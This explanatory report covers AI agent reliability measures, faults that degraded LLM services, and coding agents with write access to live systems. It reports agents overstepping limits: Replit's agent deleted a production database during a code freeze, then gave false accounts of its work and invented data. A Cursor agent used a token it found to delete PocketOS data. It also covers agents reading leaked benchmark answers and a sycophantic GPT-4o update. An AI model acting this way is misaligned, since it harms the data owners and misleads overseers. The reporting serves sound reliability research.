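| Success rate per run | At least once in eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The middle column matters to a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes an automatic test. An airline that uses an agent to issue refunds needs the last column, because it can't issue several refunds and keep only the correct one. The gap between success in a single run and success at least once in k runs can also guide training. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), this gap reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently, though it does not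 predict how much further training would help.

To estimate the chance of k successes in a row from n recorded runs, researchers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate for eight in a row is 2.2 per cent. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would satisfy eight users in a row about 17 per cent of the time. The formula is correct on average over many evaluations and works well for an average over hundreds of tasks. It is unreliable for a single task with ten runs, where nine successes would have given an estimate of 20 per cent and ten would have given 100 per cent.

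Raising an agent's average success rate on a benchmark to the power k can underestimate how often it succeeds k times out of k. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and never on the other ten. Its average is 90 per cent, and it succeeds eight times out of eight on 90 per cent of the tasks, but raising 0.9 to the power of eight gives only 43 per cent. Repeated runs are useful because they show whether failures are spread over all the tasks or confined to some of them.

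### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where similar concerns recur under different names.

*Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | p | Outcome consistency |
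|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, an erratic agent scores slightly too high because some of its results match by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The size of this error depends on the number of runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. The consistency dimension includes two other measures: whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money across runs.

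*Robustness* is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

*Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. An agent that states 90 per cent confidence earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 on a task it solved and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 on one it failed. The researchers report calibration and AUROC separately.

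*Safety* here means only that failures do limited harm. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as refunding more than the customer paid or skipping an identity check. An agent that causes a disaster in one task out of a hundred and behaves perfectly in the rest would score 0.99. For this reason the researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability and governability for agents that retain memory or act on outside systems.

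### What the study found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy ranging from 17 to 80 per cent across 15 agents, but overall reliability scores ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench but barely more reliable on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

Outcome consistency was between 0.55 and 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

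Averaged over the 15 agents in the tracker, rewording a task lowered accuracy by about 14 per cent of its normal level, compared with 5 per cent for changes of data format and 3 per cent for tool faults. Rewording had the largest effect on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently can run a different web search. This is less likely in airline tasks, where the agent has only a short list of possible actions.

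The fault test was milder than a fault rate of one in five suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the program that injected a fault then tried to repair it up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success, before the agent saw an error. Only 2.1 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore failed for good, and an agent that made 20 calls would have met no lasting fault in about two runs out of three. The result shows that agents cope with an occasional error, but not that they would cope with a tool that stays broken. The rewording test may be too harsh, since a paraphrase that lost a detail of the task would count against the agent.

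Calibration has improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but its AUROC is 0.54, so its confidence hardly separates its successes from its failures. The three most accurate agents score 0.80 or 0.81 on predictability, which is lower than the score of about 0.83 that an equally accurate agent would get by always giving its average success rate as its confidence. A company that wanted staff to check only the doubtful cases would get very little help from these agents' confidence scores in finding them.

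The latest models violate the rules much less often than earlier ones. The most common violation on τ-bench is still a wrong charge or refund.

### What the researchers corrected

The published results differ from those in the first version of the paper, partly because the original consistency formula was wrong. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the formula divided the variance between an agent's runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. The researchers had calculated the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs, the usual way to estimate a population's variance from a sample. With five runs, this made the ratio 1.25 whenever some runs succeeded and others failed. The score was then always −0.25, which the software replaced with zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as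 one that succeeded twice.

*New Paper*, the original announcement by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives outcome consistency as 30 to 75 per cent, but those figures are out of date. The tracker's current range is higher, mainly because partial agreement now earns partial credit, although the researchers also added models and changed the test software.

The other correction concerned *benchmark leakage*, in which a test's answers become available to the system under test. The researchers found three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers. The folder with a task's input also held a file with the correct answer, which the agent could open. Some folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA. Copies of the answers were also online, and agents often went straight to a known copy. An agent that looks up an answer will probably get it right on every run and be sure of it, so leakage can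 inflate consistency and calibration as well as accuracy.

The researchers removed the answers from the file, hid the name of the benchmark and blocked the common websites that host copies. Agents may still be able to reach copies on less common sites. The researchers also repaired faults that had made agents look worse than they were. For example, every task with a spreadsheet in Excel's usual format had failed because a software component was missing.

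### An agent that always fails is consistent

The least accurate agent in the tracker, which succeeds on 17 per cent of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type on all three attempts, so its outcome consistency on those tasks would be perfect by Princeton's measure.

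Rabanser and colleagues intended the score to distinguish between agents that succeed equally often. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time. If one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, its operator can give the other 40 to people. If the other agent has a 60 per cent chance on every task, its operator can't divide the work this way. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but the operator can divide the work only after finding out which 40 tasks the agent fails. That requires either repeated tests on the same kinds of task or an agent that can recognise its own failures, which most of these agents do badly. A buyer who wants a single figure would do better with the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time, because an agent that always fails scores zero on it.

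A second objection, that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway and so need no separate measure, is partly right. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.36 at 80 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Measuring consistency therefore adds a lot of information about an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, but almost none about one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Robustness still needs to be measured separately at high accuracy, because an agent can be almost perfect on a benchmark's own wording and still fail when a user phrases the request differently.

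Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, and that current agents are far from that level. *New Paper* estimates that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will follow it, because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Their data cannot test this expectation.

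Such targets are harder to reach on longer tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and that a fatal mistake is equally likely at every moment of the work. It would then complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 60 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 19 minutes. For a 99 per cent success rate, the tasks could take a person no more than about 52 seconds, and for 99.9 per cent, about 5 seconds. These figures are rough because real tasks have easy and difficult stretches, but an agent that sometimes completes hour-long tasks may be reliable only on very short ones.

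*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers some support for separate measures. It applies several of the Princeton measures to five OpenAI agents on CORE-Bench, where accuracy no longer separates the best agents, and argues that such measures can keep a benchmark useful after accuracy scores stop rising.

### How strong the evidence is

The headline comparison between reliability and accuracy depends on how much room each score has to rise. The overall reliability score is an average of robustness, predictability and consistency. Robustness is already 0.92 for the agent with the lowest overall score and is 0.94 for the agent with the highest. Between the same two agents, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84 and consistency from 0.72 to 0.82. The slow improvement in overall reliability therefore partly reflects how little room robustness had to rise. The slow improvement in consistency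 is the most informative finding, because there was still plenty of room above 0.82.

A review on PREreview, a platform for open reviews of research, criticises the equal weights in the first version because, in finance, an agent that breaks the rules matters far more than one whose running costs vary. The reviewer also says that the measures may overlap, so that the overall score counts the same strength twice. In response to such concerns, Rabanser and colleagues say that users can choose their own weights or leave out a measure that does not suit their purpose. For example, a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time. They also say that they chose their measures before running the experiments, so that the results could not influence the choice.

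The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the PREreview reviewer notes that nobody has established how reliable it is as a judge. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to compare its judgements with people's. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single *scaffold* for each. A scaffold is the software around a model that passes it the results of its tools and decides when to stop or retry. Companies often make agents more reliable by improving the scaffold, so the study may be a poor description of the agents they use. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

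### Newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models that the Princeton study did not include. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from retail, travel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. As in τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database. The user reveals some of the necessary facts only when the agent asks. An attempt fails if the agent leaves out a required change or makes one it should not have. Every model attempted every task 20 times.

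| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol does better than GPT-6 Astra on single runs, but the tasks Astra solves on every run are more than twice as many as Sol's, and Astra mostly fails on the rest. Because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, Astra is easier to use safely if its operator can find out which tasks it cannot do.

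Li and colleagues stress how far the scores fall between the first column and the second. Yet Claude Opus 5 solved almost half the tasks 20 times in a row, whereas it would have solved only about 0.03 per cent of them if it had the same 66.5 per cent chance on every task. The two models at the top of the second column are far more consistent than their average success rates would suggest, and the large differences in that column show that consistency can vary greatly between models of similar accuracy. This suggests that greater ability does not have to bring inconsistency. It does not refute the Princeton trend, because the benchmark and the scaffold are different and the results for these four models do not show how older ones would have done. By the 3/n rule, 20 successes in a row show only that an agent's failure rate on a task is below about 15 per cent.

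On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues classed an average of 80 per cent of failed runs as tool-use errors, meaning that the agent did not recover from an error message, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The share was 97 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Retrying usually cleared the tool faults that Princeton simulated, but an agent that searches for a booking under the wrong name has to work out what it did wrong.

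Success and consistency also vary greatly with the kind of task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81 per cent of retail runs but only 50 per cent of travel bookings, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 69 per cent of retail runs but only 8 per cent of car insurance runs. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on that type than on another, while GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on it.

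Variation between runs can also change which model appears to be the best. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555, or 0.9 percentage points. Its developers ran two more rounds to check whether such rankings would hold. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks in which single-run scores varied by up to six points depending on the run, much more than the gap between Gemini and Claude.

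Sediqin and colleagues at the company Centific also examined whether successes were genuine. They ran five agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks moved between pass, partial success and failure over five runs. They then put 84 recorded passes through four checks: whether the benchmark's grading program gave the same result again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether the result was stable. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. Some of the other 65 may still have been valid, because a pass also counted as unconfirmed when the researchers could not run the grading program again. The results nevertheless show that a benchmark can credit an agent for work that the agent did not do. Repeated runs alone would not expose an agent that invents a plausible answer every time.

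### Reliability and autonomy

The reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that help a person from agents that act alone. A coding assistant that is wrong one time in ten can still help a programmer who reads every suggestion, but a customer-service agent that is wrong as often, and unpredictably, passes its mistakes directly to customers.

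Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for banks and their regulators. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | Not needed, because a person does the task | Drafting a summary for an analyst |
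| T1 | Helps with single actions on request | The person using it | Drafting one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving each important action | The person approving | Filling in a loan application |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | A person, once the agent asks | Closing minor alerts about suspicious trades |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Blocking a card payment that looks fraudulent |

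The agent's discrimination matters most at T3, because a person steps in only if the agent recognises that it needs help. An agent with an AUROC close to 0.5 would ask for help almost at random. At T4 no one is available to help, so safety depends on software that blocks actions outside the limits, a form of secure constraint.

A person who must approve every action may provide less protection than one would expect from the rules. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action 5 per cent of the time. If the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 0.5 per cent of all actions are wrong. If the reviewer has become used to clicking "approve" and catches only one in ten, the figure is 4.5 per cent. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by its approval records. If reviewers approve everything immediately and never change or reject a proposal, a system designed for T2 counts as T3. A bank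 can test its reviewers by inserting wrong but harmless proposals and counting how many they catch. Hsu and colleagues add that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is not paying attention.

They also want each claim of reliability to cover one particular installation, with its own model, tools, permissions and limits. Under their scheme, a bank could claim only that an agent works at a stated tier, for stated tasks, with stated actions allowed and stated controls in place. Failing a critical safety test would block the claim, however good the agent's average performance. The claim would also have an expiry date, and a change to the model that could alter the agent's behaviour would ordinarily cancel it sooner.

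## Language-model services whose answers got worse unnoticed

Most customers reach a language model through a service that its operator can change at any time, so a success rate measured in one month may not hold in the next. The software between the customer and the model's learned weights forwards each request to a server, runs the calculation on one of several kinds of chip and picks the words of the answer. Unlike drift in hospital data, a mistake in this software can make the answers worse even if both the weights and the users stay the same.

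Three faults worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the faults arose and why Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find them.

### Three overlapping faults

A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a window of a million *tokens* (words or parts of words). From 5 August its software sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for this long window. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

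Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first one, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on the last platform, Amazon's cloud, by 18 September. In its public notice of 9 September, Anthropic described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*), and the figure of 16 per cent came out eight days later.

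The corrupted output began on 25 August, when engineers deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might have obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. It continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

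The compiler fault was harder to diagnose. To choose each token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the system sometimes discarded the most likely token when random sampling was off, because parts of the calculation ran at different precision. As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4122, which a 16-bit number format rounds to 0.4121. If a later step keeps only tokens that reach the unrounded maximum of 0.4122, it discards that token.

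Engineers installed a workaround at the time. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August), they deployed a rewrite meant to remove the cause and took the workaround out. As with Waymo's school-bus update, the change activated a dormant fault. This one was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and the workaround had also been hiding it. Claude's software used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and its compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results.

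The errors occurred only with certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip processes together). They could also appear or disappear when an engineer switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the fault in that model. They then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

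### Why the company's tests missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests on each change and deployed it to a small "canary" group first. The benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in how the company distributed requests.

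Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A short calculation shows how noisy they can be. Suppose a service answers 90 per cent of test prompts correctly and a fault lowers this to 88 per cent. An operator tests n prompts before a change and n different ones after it. The measured difference has a variance of (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n, or 0.1956 / n. If the operator accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, the fall must be 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49, standard errors wide. This gives

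n = 2.49² × 0.1956 / 0.02² ≈ 3,000 prompts for each version.

The table assumes that a faulty server answers 60 per cent of prompts correctly instead of 90. Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts, so a fault that affects only some requests is very hard to find with a general test.

| Share of test prompts that reach a faulty server | Overall success | Prompts needed for each version |
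|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.8% | 195,000 |
| 6.7% | 88% | 3,000 |
| 16% | 85.2% | 580 |
| 100% | 60% | 23 |

An operator who spreads test prompts over all the servers would almost certainly miss the fault in the first row, but could find it by testing each group of servers separately with a few dozen prompts.

Using the same prompts before and after a change also helps. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, advise counting only the prompts whose result flips between right and wrong. If accuracy has not changed, flips in either direction are equally likely. Suppose 160 of 1,600 prompts flip, 96 from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that bad less than 1 per cent of the time. When a tenth of prompts flip, which Kübler and colleagues consider typical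 for models modified to run faster, about 1,550 prompts are enough to detect a two-point fall.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. An operator who runs a test every day with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will get about 18 a year, and engineers may start to ignore them. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent raises the number of prompts each test needs from 1,550 to about 3,900.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

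Some answers flip even when nobody has changed anything. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the service draws tokens at random. An operator can make it always choose the most likely token by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

The reason is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 1000, 4 and 4 in two ways:

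(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does a huge number of additions for each token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that when a language model generates text, the order changes with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had attributed the changing order to a chip's parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

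*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two cores and must add up four numbers for each request. When there is a single request, the chip splits the work between the cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four requests, each core can process whole requests, so the chip computes ((a + b) + c) + d. For the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the three-digit computer would get 1010 when the request is processed alone and 1000 when it is processed with three others.

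Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

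The remedy is to make every calculation *batch-invariant*, which means adding the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. Batch-invariant calculations are slower because the chip can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

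Other studies have measured larger losses in server capacity. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculation reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74 per cent. They propose a faster method that processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch size constant while the answers are generated. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when one request in a batch of 11 required a reproducible answer, the slower calculation applied to all 11 and output fell by 56 per cent. They suggest this may be why operators use such modes mainly for debugging.

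The modes meant to keep results the same across batches also do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With a small Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical results in every comparison. With a small Gemma model, results matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches under one setting and 242 under another. Qin and colleagues built a program with a machine-checked proof that its results do not depend on the batch, although the proof relies on assumptions about the compiler and the chip. They point out that reproducible results can still be wrong, as they would be from a program that always returned zeros.

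A model's answers also usually can't be reproduced exactly on different hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and type of chips can change a model's answers even at temperature zero, especially when the model reasons at length before answering. A service that uses three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, therefore can't detect a fault just by checking whether all three give the same words.

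The 80 answers about Feynman may all be equally good, so variation alone is not a sign of a fault. But it makes faults harder to find, because an engineer who repeats a user's failed request may get a good answer. It is also one reason agents perform inconsistently when they attempt the same task many times.

### Faults in the product around the model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, is a similar account of complaints about Claude Code. This time the company said that its servers had worked correctly, and it traced the problems to three changes in the product.

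| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | 3 per cent lower score on one test |

Anthropic had made the first change to reduce long waits, after tests showed only slightly worse results. The second change contained a programming error. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it deleted it again at every later step. Claude carried on with the task while losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the error. An unrelated experiment also hid it in most sessions when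 staff tested the public version.

Anthropic's instruction to the model to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the drop in answer quality only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs broad tests for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and has promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public.

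### An update that users liked

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because further training had made the model *sycophantic*. This time the servers ran the new version as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and the model flattered people but also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

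The tests before release had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because users in the trial liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

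A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing any more about whether the advice was good for them. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI says that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same ratings, so it also favoured the tendency that training had strengthened.

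Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have caused the problem. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the numerical results look good.

### Watching a service after release

Operators can limit the harm from a bad change by releasing it in stages, starting with a few users. Anthropic has added *soak periods*, in which a change that might make Claude less capable runs for a while before wider release. But a staged release works only if the fault shows up in the early group. The routing fault affected few requests until a separate change 24 days later, and the deletion error occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour.

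Continuous tests on the live servers can catch faults that appear later, and Anthropic said after the 2025 faults that it would run them. Some faults can also be caught without test prompts, by automatically checking live answers for a simple symptom such as stray foreign characters, but sycophancy and poor reasoning have no such symptom. Suppose one English answer in 100,000 normally contains a stray foreign character, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. A check of 10,000 live answers would then find about ten instead of the usual zero.

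When users complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the autumn of 2025, the company's engineers tested it on each type of hardware. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed them. They also moved all staff to the version that customers use and removed more than 60 switches that turned individual features on or off. Each switch can double the number of possible configurations, so nobody can test them all.

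The investigation found several small causes for the complaints but no single large one. One was an error that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. To find such cases, OpenAI had changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that produced it. This makes even a few reports useful, because ten complaints about one group of machines are much stronger evidence than ten scattered across the service.

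User reports were essential in all these cases, but they are hard to interpret. Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. In November 2026 Anthropic denied new accusations that Claude was deliberately spoiling some users' work, but acknowledged an error in the first two days of its Fable 5 model, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*. Some of the accusers had asked Claude to explain itself, but Drew Breunig, a software founder quoted in the same report, objected that such explanations prove nothing, because a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if it made the right decision.

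Records of what a model did are better evidence. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she described closely match the faults it found. Customers can keep similar records and run their own fixed set of prompts through the service every week, rather than wait for the operator to notice a problem.

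## Agents with write access to live systems

Many coding agents have *write access* (permission to change or delete data) to *production* systems (the ones that real customers use). One wrong command from such an agent can do more harm than thousands of poor answers. OpenAI undid its sycophantic update by restoring the previous version of the model, but a company whose agent has deleted its customer records can recover them only if a copy survives somewhere the agent did not reach.

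### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a coding agent that builds apps from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with it and posted about his progress. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He also found that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports.

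Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On 18 July he announced that it had deleted his production database anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent's messages listed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies as lost.

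The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a *rollback*, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. By the next day he had found that the rollback worked, and he got his data back. Replit had stated in its documentation that a rollback covers database changes, The Stack reported, but the agent had no access to that documentation, according to SaaStr. On 20 July the agent changed code again, seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform.

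SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against unauthorised changes. The Register takes the same figure from a video in which Lemkin also described the agent filling a database with 4,000 fictional people, so some of the warnings may not have been about the freeze.

In its messages, the agent blamed "panic" after some database queries came back empty. Like Claude's explanations of its own failed sessions, this is poor evidence of the cause. The set-up explains more, because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live customers, which SaaStr had never imagined. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and wrote that this should never be possible.

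Masad announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollbacks and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. By 22 July Lemkin was using Replit again.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can access only a read-only copy of the production database. If the agent removes a column or table during development, publishing the app removes it from production too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. The agent can therefore no longer delete live data directly, but a user who approves a change without checking it can still complete a deletion that the agent prepared. Replit also warns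 that some older apps may still use one database for both development and production.

### PocketOS and Amazon

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, it was doing routine work in *staging*, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found a *token* (a string of characters that works like a password) stored elsewhere and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

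According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Railway did not ask for confirmation, and Crane had not known that it kept PocketOS's latest backups in the same volume. PocketOS also had not realised that the token allowed such access, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which warns that some details come from the chatbot itself. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that others have pointed out that user error cannot be ruled out.

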